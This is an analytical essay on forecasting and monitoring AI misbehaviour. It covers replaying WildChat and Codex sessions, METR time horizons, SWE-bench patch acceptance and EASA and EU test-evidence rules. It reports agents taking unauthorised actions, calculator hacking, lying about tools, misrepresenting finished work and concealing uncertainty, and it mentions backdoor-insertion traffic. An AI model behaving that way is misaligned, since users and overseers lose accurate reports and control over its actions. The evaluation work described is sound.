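
OpenAI reports a rough check for its internal coding agents. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring showed increases of similar size after employees began using Sol. But GPT-5.4 seems to be the only model for which OpenAI has published a full set of forecasts alongside the rates it later measured.

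## Repeating the forecast with public conversations

The forecasts above depend on private ChatGPT conversations, so only OpenAI could have made them. OpenAI has also tested a version that outsiders could use, which replays public conversations from WildChat instead.

### Who talked to WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. One chatbot was based on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement about data collection and then confirm in a pop-up window that the researchers could publish their data. The researchers collected about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and released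 the addresses only in scrambled form.

These volunteers were probably unusual. Zhao and colleagues think that most had some connection to IT, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from a registered account. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free service may also have attracted people with low incomes or in countries where ChatGPT is banned. A quarter of the addresses were in Russia or China, which would fit with this.

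Zhao and colleagues also warn that users from IT might skew the data toward coding questions, but coding made up 6.7% of the English conversations they classified. The largest category, "assisting or creative writing", made up 61.9%, while writing accounted for 24% of ChatGPT use in July 2025. The real gap may be smaller because the two sets of labels differ.

The conversations are also old and short. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of them, so a new model often has to continue a conversation that a much weaker one began. About 59% consist of a single exchange. Even among heavy users, who had at least 100 conversations and had been active for at least 90 days, conversations averaged only 2.6 exchanges in a later, larger release of WildChat. The average was 6.0 for the 300 ChatGPT users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), who met the same criteria. Karnam and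 colleagues also point out that WildChat users knew from the start that others might read their conversations, which may have changed what they wrote.

The larger release runs to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o. However, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), it leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which makes it a poor basis for forecasting disallowed content. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found large numbers of near-identical automated prompts in its later months, for tasks such as translation, and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. They compared the rest with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat conversations resembled those of Copilot's most active users more than those of its typical users. Copilot is tied to a search engine, so typical ChatGPT users may resemble WildChat users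 more than typical Copilot users do.

### Comparing WildChat forecasts with ChatGPT

OpenAI used the original release, which ends in May 2024. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They then graded the replies and compared the failure rates with those measured in ChatGPT after release. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report results from a wider version of the same test in a companion blog post. They add two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and use a slightly different list of failures, so their figures differ from the paper's:

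| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the forecast rates | Average error 2.44x | 95% of forecasts within about 11x |
| Correlation with production rates | Positive | 0.65 |
| Comparison between models | Picked the better of two 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation 0.57 |
| Average error on misaligned behaviour | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1x | 4.0x |

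The paper's forecasts had an average error of 1.75x with recent private data and 2.44x with WildChat. These averages are probably geometric means, which give extreme errors less weight. For GPT-5.4 with private data, the rates in the paper give a geometric mean of 1.75x but an ordinary mean of about 2.6x, which is higher because of the forecast for calculator hacking.

The companion post gives a better idea of how far off a single forecast can be. An error of up to 11x means that a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 110. Such a forecast can help separate rare failures from common ones, since the rates span four orders of magnitude, but it is too imprecise for a decision that depends on a twofold difference.

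WildChat data identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, somewhat more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's private data correctly predicted 20 of 27 changes between successive models (74%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 16 (59%). WildChat's accuracy seems to fall between the two, although its figure also covers other categories.

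GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the WildChat replay, at about the same rate as in ChatGPT. No conversation from 2023 could have contained this behaviour, so replaying old conversations can reveal a new failure if it comes from the new model.

OpenAI could probably reduce some of the error without collecting new data. It sampled messages for its private forecasts but took only one reply from each WildChat conversation. In WildChat as a whole, about 59% of prefixes chosen this way would contain a single user message. Sampling messages would lower that to about 39%. OpenAI also didn't reweight the conversations to match ChatGPT's published mix of topics.

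### Failures tied to agentic use

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their 19 categories as closely connected to agentic use, in which a model works through a longer task with tools. The six are fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, lying about tools, calculator hacking, misrepresenting finished work and falsely promising to work in the background. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others.

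The factor of 37 can't describe a typical forecast in these six categories, because they make up almost a third of all forecasts and 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. It is probably a ratio of ordinary means, inflated by a few enormous errors. Even so, forecasts based on WildChat can be badly wrong for these failures, which is unsurprising given how few WildChat conversations involve tools.

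All the production rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that WildChat can be used to forecast anything about Codex or other coding agents, where the conversations would differ even more from those in WildChat.

### Forecasting without OpenAI's resources

An outsider would usually have to grade replies without seeing the model's full reasoning, which developers keep private. OpenAI simulated this by giving the grader only the tool calls and final replies. The average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5x to 3.1x in the paper, which could be due to chance, and from 3.6x to 4.0x in the post. The error grew more in some categories. For concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

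In this test, OpenAI still ran the models with the same safeguards and sampling system as in production, whereas an outsider would normally have only the API. A poor match with the live service caused the largest errors for GPT-5.4, so an outsider's forecasts could be considerably worse than OpenAI's, even with the same WildChat conversations. An outsider would also need access to the model before release for the result to count as a forecast.

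Even OpenAI's sample of 100,000 conversations can easily miss failures rarer than about 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three.

### Ranking models from four laboratories

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from rival companies, which can't share private logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. They had GPT-5.4 flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. They used this method instead of OpenAI's list of failures because the laboratories have different rules about acceptable content.

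Sheahan and Carroll compared this ranking with one from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri uses an automated agent to test a model in long conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores the model's behaviour. Its scenarios test for serious problems such as deception, help with misuse and resistance to oversight. The Petri scores came from *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 possible pairs, 53 were in the same order, a difference equivalent to moving one model two places. Some points in Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to work out which models they were.

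This close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. The same general tendency may govern how a model behaves in ordinary chat and when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to requests too readily, in which case we can't learn much from either ranking about rare, serious misbehaviour.

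The second explanation seems more likely to me, since whatever varies most between models can easily dominate an overall score. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for deception or resistance to oversight would help settle the question. Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the rankings will be similar even though the tests are quite different.

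Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models because it follows the same rules about what is acceptable. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, because Anthropic built Petri and has no reason to favour OpenAI. A strong bias in the OpenAI judge should have made the two rankings differ.

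None of this tests the accuracy of failure rates for other companies' models. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's newer models better than that of other companies' models. Only Anthropic, Google and the other developers have the production rates needed to check the accuracy for their own models.

### Giving outsiders better evidence

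Williams and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence about how a model will behave comes from private production data, which only the developers have. A developer therefore chooses the sample and the grader used to assess its own model, and decides whether to publish the result. Several methods could make outsiders less dependent on the developer, but they would reduce users' privacy by different amounts.

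Sheahan and Carroll want new public datasets of conversations that people have agreed to share, including long conversations that use tools and span several sessions. They ask AI companies to check such datasets against private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing in WildChat, argues that without public data, only companies have accurate information about how people use chatbots.

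Public datasets pose the greatest privacy risk. WildChat's creators tried to remove personal details, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites later studies that found sensitive information still in the data. The creators also redact data when a user asks them to, but they can't remove it from copies that others have downloaded. The agentic conversations that Sheahan and Carroll most want would probably be riskier, because they can include source code, documents and emails from people who never agreed to share them.

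In data donation, people give researchers their conversations without making them public. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users $5 each to request and donate their conversations, collecting about 138,000. Most probably took place before the donors knew of the study, so the donors had less reason to censor themselves than WildChat's users did. Health and finance were the most common topics. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) got its conversations from a commercial provider that pays people for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories.

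Donated conversations would be less useful for forecasts than the same number of independent ones, because one person's conversations may have similar outcomes. If those outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the 138,000 conversations would carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. Karnam and colleagues also promised not to share the data with third parties and to delete it within three years of finishing the project, so other researchers can't check their results.

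Replaying a conversation through an API would send it to the model's developer. That matters less if the developer already has the conversation, which is partly why Karnam and colleagues chose an OpenAI model to label their data. Testing Claude on the same conversations would disclose them to Anthropic, whose products the donors may never have used.

Auditors could instead run their own graders on a developer's private logs, inside the developer's systems and under its supervision. OpenAI doesn't propose this in either of its two publications. The safeguards could resemble those in Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot, although Tomlinson works at Microsoft and Hicke was an intern there. In that study, software removed personal details, the data stayed in secure systems, and the researchers reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 users. Auditors would get recent, representative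 data, and no conversations would become public. But people outside the company would gain access to users' conversations, possibly without their consent, and the auditors would have to trust that the logs were complete.

Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their forecasts in system cards and later report how accurate they were. This approach protects users' privacy best, because developers release only failure rates. Publishing forecasts first also makes them harder to adjust afterward, but outsiders still have to accept the developer's own count of its failures.

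Published production rates would also let outsiders make simple forecasts. Using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's would have given a geometric mean error of about 1.8x, compared with WildChat's average of 2.44x across three models. But old rates can't show which failures will become more common or reveal new ones. WildChat can give some indication of both, and can expose gross errors in a developer's figures. If a developer reported that its chatbot harassed users 50 times less often than a WildChat replay suggested, outsiders would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

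## Coding agents in tests and at work

Forecasts based on public chats were least accurate for failures that involve tools, and coding agents use tools constantly. A coding agent is a model that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls other software until it has finished a task. Developers usually test an agent by giving it a self-contained task and having software check the result. At work, a person may watch the agent, answer its questions, stop it early and decide whether to keep its code.

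### Where people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and on its API, which serves the agents of thousands of customers. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it studied 998,481 separate API tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email.

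Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The heavy emphasis on coding in agent benchmarks matches the job market badly, but it matches what agents do now much better. However, sampling by tool call probably exaggerates software's share, because an agent that edits the same file 30 times is counted 30 times.

Claude scored the calls for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm), and Anthropic averaged the scores within clusters of similar actions. Most clusters scored low. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. The highest average Anthropic lists, 6.0, was for a cluster about hiding backdoors in code to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were evaluations. If so, a safety test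 built from the riskiest API traffic would partly copy other people's tests.

0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. The share of sessions with such an action could be much higher. If every session had 100 calls and irreversible ones occurred at random, about 55% of sessions would contain at least one.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it do so throughout about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions throughout more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

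Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. But the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user. These users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

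Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops itself more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). A benchmark without a user can't measure whether an agent asks at the right moment or uses corrections well.

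Agents seem to get less supervision on harder work. On the API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for complex ones. Claude classified these calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true figures are probably lower.

### How long an agent works at a time

Anthropic measured how long Claude works in each Claude Code turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Despite these short turns, a later Anthropic study found that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

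The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product all contributed.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of what agents can do, called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

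METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *β* were 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes.

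The formula doesn't include the agent's running time, so an agent that finishes a five-hour task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

One comparison in Anthropic's study is easy to misread because it sets human working time against the agent's running time. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures would match if the agent worked seven times as fast as a person, since 42 minutes would then cover 4.9 hours of human work. At three times human speed, it would cover about two hours. METR's estimate is also imprecise. In a note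 on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models could handle. The steady growth in turn length between model releases is better evidence for this, because it suggests that people could get longer stretches of work from models they already had. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, better models could explain both changes, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded. Many requests are also small, so a 45-second turn doesn't show that a user is holding the agent back.

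### Why a horizon doesn't forecast success at work

A time horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight. METR also chooses mostly tasks that current models can't do but newer ones might within a year or two. Evaluators need hard tasks to measure progress, but these make the mix much harder than the work people bring to Claude Code.

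The mix of tasks can also change between versions of a test. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it said the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new horizons measure something slightly different from the old ones.

METR's tasks also require no prior knowledge of a project. METR likens a two-hour task to work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace five hours of work by a programmer experienced with the project.

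Even within the test, the 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work resembled the tasks it always failed would rarely get a good result.

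The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, the median Claude Code turn would correspond to about five minutes of human work. For requests of that size, human time may be a poor predictor of whether the agent will succeed.

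METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

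In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that the tasks agents can handle in real research work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Such a gap could arise because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. But employees also choose which tasks to give an agent, which affects the measured success rate at every task length. If people give an agent harder tasks as it improves, its success rate could stay flat.

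### Code that passes the tests but isn't accepted

A benchmark may count work as successful that users would reject, even when its tasks match those in real use. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems reported in open-source software. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patched program passes a set of tests. In a real project, the people who maintain the code must also agree to merge the patch.

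METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The agents used GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they were not told who had written each patch.

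The human patches provide a baseline, because maintainers can disagree about good code. Although every one of these patches had once been good enough to merge, the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. The first two AI figures below are calculated from METR's counts and average differences:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, relative to the human baseline |
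|---|---|---|---|
| AI attempts | 56% | 21% | Just over 30% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. In the weighted sum, this gap arises entirely within types, because the problems and patches are identical and only the scoring rule differs.

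METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse.

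Many rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored a project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Newer Claude models did better on code quality, and GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Claude models. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had led the field at release.

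The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR also made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although projects normally require them. The result can't be applied directly to newer models, but it shows that reading a 60% benchmark score as a 60% chance of usable code can be misleading.

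### Replaying an agent's session

OpenAI's chat forecasts required a new model to write only one reply to an old conversation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and the result of each can depend on files, outside services and the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the old model ran a program, saw an error and edited one file. If the new model edits a different file, the recorded output from the next run no longer applies. To continue the replay, testers need the output the new edit would have produced, but the code and services may have changed since the original session.

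Giving the unreleased model access to the live systems would provide real outputs, but the model could then leak private information or damage something, which are among the harms the replay is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead used a tool simulator, a second language model that supplies the result of each tool call. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, drawn from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn while GPT-5.4 acted as the tool simulator, with four aids:

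1. **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary service failure. For a similar call, it can adapt the recorded result. This helps less when the new model takes a very different approach.
2. **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in an isolated container, including files the programmer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. It can run commands there if they don't need a network or other outside systems.
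3. **A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.** This shows the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
4. **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

To test realism, the researchers showed another model, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared start of a session followed by the real and simulated final turns in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. This judge chose the simulated turn 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and combining them helped more.

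### How far to trust the simulation

The 11.6% result shows that the judge could recognise a crude simulation. The judge's failure to recognise the better one is harder to interpret, because a programmer who knew the code might notice mistakes that a language model overlooks. The judge and the simulator were also based on the same model and could overlook the same mistakes. The researchers had refined the prompts for both over eight rounds, so the simulator may have become especially good at fooling this judge.

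Another reason to doubt the judge is that GPT-5.4 produced the real turns and GPT-5.5 produced the simulated ones. A good enough judge might have noticed differences between the two models even if the tools were perfectly realistic. A score near 50% therefore suggests both that the tools were realistic and that the judge missed some real differences.

An average over all sessions is also a poor measure of rare failures. If the simulator were unconvincing only in the one session in a thousand where an agent might do something harmful, the judge's overall score would hardly change, but the forecast of that harm could be badly wrong.

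A more direct check is whether a simulation reproduces known failure rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions in simulation, the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of those in real use. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 probably repeated many of the tool calls it had made in the original sessions. A new model is likely to depart from them more often, so the simulator would have to generate more of the results itself instead of using recorded ones.

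The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary compares this forecast with GPT-5.5's rates in real use, so the experiment doesn't yet show that the method can forecast a new agent's failures. OpenAI's rough check on GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence that it can.

All the sessions also came from OpenAI's employees, who work on the company's own code and may supervise agents differently than its customers do. An agent that rarely causes trouble at OpenAI could behave differently in a small business with poorly documented software and nobody checking its work.

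Old sessions may be an especially poor guide to how a model will behave if it can work much longer than its predecessors. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that limited internal use of such a model had revealed new kinds of unwanted behaviour that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, used the incidents to build new evaluations and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

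## What aviation and EU rules ask of test evidence

Developers of language models have to guess or measure how people will use their models. An aircraft manufacturer can state in advance the conditions in which a component may operate, test it in those conditions and forbid its use in any others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds its guidance on machine learning around these stated conditions and requires the test data to represent them. EU rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models also call for results that hold outside the test, but they don't limit a model to a stated use.

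### The operational design domain

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers conditions for the whole system, such as weather and geography. The operational design domain (ODD) covers conditions for the component that contains the learned model, in more detail. For example, if a system is for daylight flights, the ODD of its camera component might also have to specify the height of the sun and the amount of glare.

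To define these conditions, an applicant lists who will use the system, what they will use it for, where they will use it, and how they and the system will divide the work. The scenarios have to include some in which the system isn't working properly. The applicant also has to note any condition that depends on another, such as a permitted speed range that varies with altitude.

Engineers can check ordinary software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement, but they can't do this with a learned model because its behaviour comes from its data. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the newest draft of the paper, EASA treats the ODD as a "proxy" for that tracing. The applicant may be unable to explain a particular output, but can show that the model produced it within the limits covered by its data and tests.

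The data must therefore be complete, meaning they cover every part of the domain, and representative, meaning they resemble the data the component will receive in operation. A data set with equal numbers of clear and hazy days could be complete but unrepresentative if nine in ten flights are in clear weather.

### Testing a component within its limits

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that points out nearby aircraft to a pilot, who remains responsible for avoiding them. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The company declares that the system is for daylight flights below 10,000 feet, with visibility of at least 5 km. It divides these conditions into 60 groups, one for each combination of four bands of visibility, three positions of the sun and five kinds of background.

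By the rule of three, if a group has 300 independent encounters without a miss, there is 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. Testing all 60 groups this way takes 18,000 encounters. If the company wants 95% confidence that all 60 miss rates are below 1%, it needs about 700 encounters without a miss per group, or 42,000 in total. Successive frames from one flight would not count as independent encounters, because they look so much alike.

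If the miss rate is below 1% in every group, it is also below 1% overall, no matter how the mix of encounters changes, so the company no longer needs to know how often pilots will fly in haze. It still needs representative data within each group, because a bound measured on easy encounters would not hold for harder ones.

The declared limits also deal with encounters that the company never tested. Untested requests leave the estimate from the weighted sum incomplete. Instead of testing at night, the company forbids pilots to rely on the system then, so night encounters have a share of zero in the sum as long as pilots comply.

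A miss rate of 1% would still be far too high if the aircraft's safety depended on the component. EASA says it has little operating experience with its guidance and still lacks ways to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It will therefore initially accept no components trained on labelled examples at the two highest levels of development assurance, which apply where a failure would be most serious.

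Approval under the second issue covers only frozen models, which can't keep learning in service. The system must also record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations. The people monitoring the system use the ODD to decide what to look for, such as flights outside the declared limits. At a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators also ask applicants how they will detect misuse, declining performance and data drift (a change in the incoming data).

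The argument depends on a complete list of conditions. If the list omits rain on the lens, all 60 groups could pass and the system could still fail on a wet day within its declared limits. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA gives limited guidance on how to derive an ODD from assumptions about operations.

### The legal status of the aviation texts

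None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the objectives in its second issue as a first set, not a definitive or detailed means of compliance. EASA (2026) released the newest text, Proposed Issue 03, in June and opened it to comments until August 12. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge), and systems that people supervise remotely or not at all.

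EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for what it calls detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by September 10 EASA had not yet published its responses or a planned second proposal with requirements for particular areas of aviation.

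The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. One article requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose. EU law therefore requires test data to represent use, but only for systems that have an intended purpose.

### What the EU Code requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter on how providers of these models can meet their duties. People who drafted the chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would concern only about 5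 to 15 providers.

The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that it complies with the Act, which is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled.

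In November 2024, before the Code existed, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) wrote that no standards governed the quality of such evaluations, and proposed four: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code includes the first three. For external validity, it requires providers to calibrate evaluations well enough that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Providers can show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. They therefore have to account for differences between the test and real use, but don't have to draw their test prompts from real use.

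Another provision comes closer to requiring realism, because it makes evaluators use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. These are methods that bring out what a model can do, such as giving it better tools or more computing time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the provider expects people to use it. Evaluators therefore need stress tests that imitate a skilled attacker as well as more ordinary requests that reflect expected use.

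The Code gives most attention to stress tests. Every provider has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Stress tests suit these risks because events such as attempts to build a weapon are too rare for a sample of ordinary conversations to reveal much about them.

### Outside evaluators and new findings

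Providers must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the provider has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators' access may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. These examples all concern the model itself, so an evaluator could have all of them without knowing what users ask.

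The first exception also depends on the kind of evidence that outside evaluators are supposed to check. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can show that a model is "similarly safe" partly through comparable benchmark performance. Two models with the same scores may still fail at different rates in use.

Evaluation continues after release. Under the Code, providers must monitor a released model, for example by collecting users' feedback and incident reports, and use what they learn in their risk analysis. METR (2025) has published a template for safety frameworks, based partly on the Code, in which a developer decides in advance when to run brief or full evaluations. The template also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

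A provider must update its risk report to the Commission's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations. A provider that learned its tests had poorly predicted the model's behaviour in use could therefore have to revise the report even if the model hadn't changed.

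### The same argument for a chat model

Now suppose that many users of a general chat model ask it for medical advice. We can try to repeat the steps that worked for the camera system:

| Step | Camera system | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| State the use | Pointing out nearby aircraft to a pilot | Helping with almost anything |
| Set limits | Daylight, below 10,000 feet, visibility of at least 5 km | None that covers every medical question |
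| Test within the limits | Encounters in all 60 groups | Past conversations and cases that testers write |
| Fix what was approved | Model frozen at approval | Developer may change the model, its tools or its system prompt |
| Monitor | Compare flights with the declared limits | Compare new conversations with older ones |

The chat model has some counterpart for every step except setting limits. Without limits, testers can't show that their cases are complete, because there is no finished list of conditions to cover. Monitoring is also weaker, because a night flight clearly breaches the camera system's limits, but the chat model has no limits that an unfamiliar medical question could breach.

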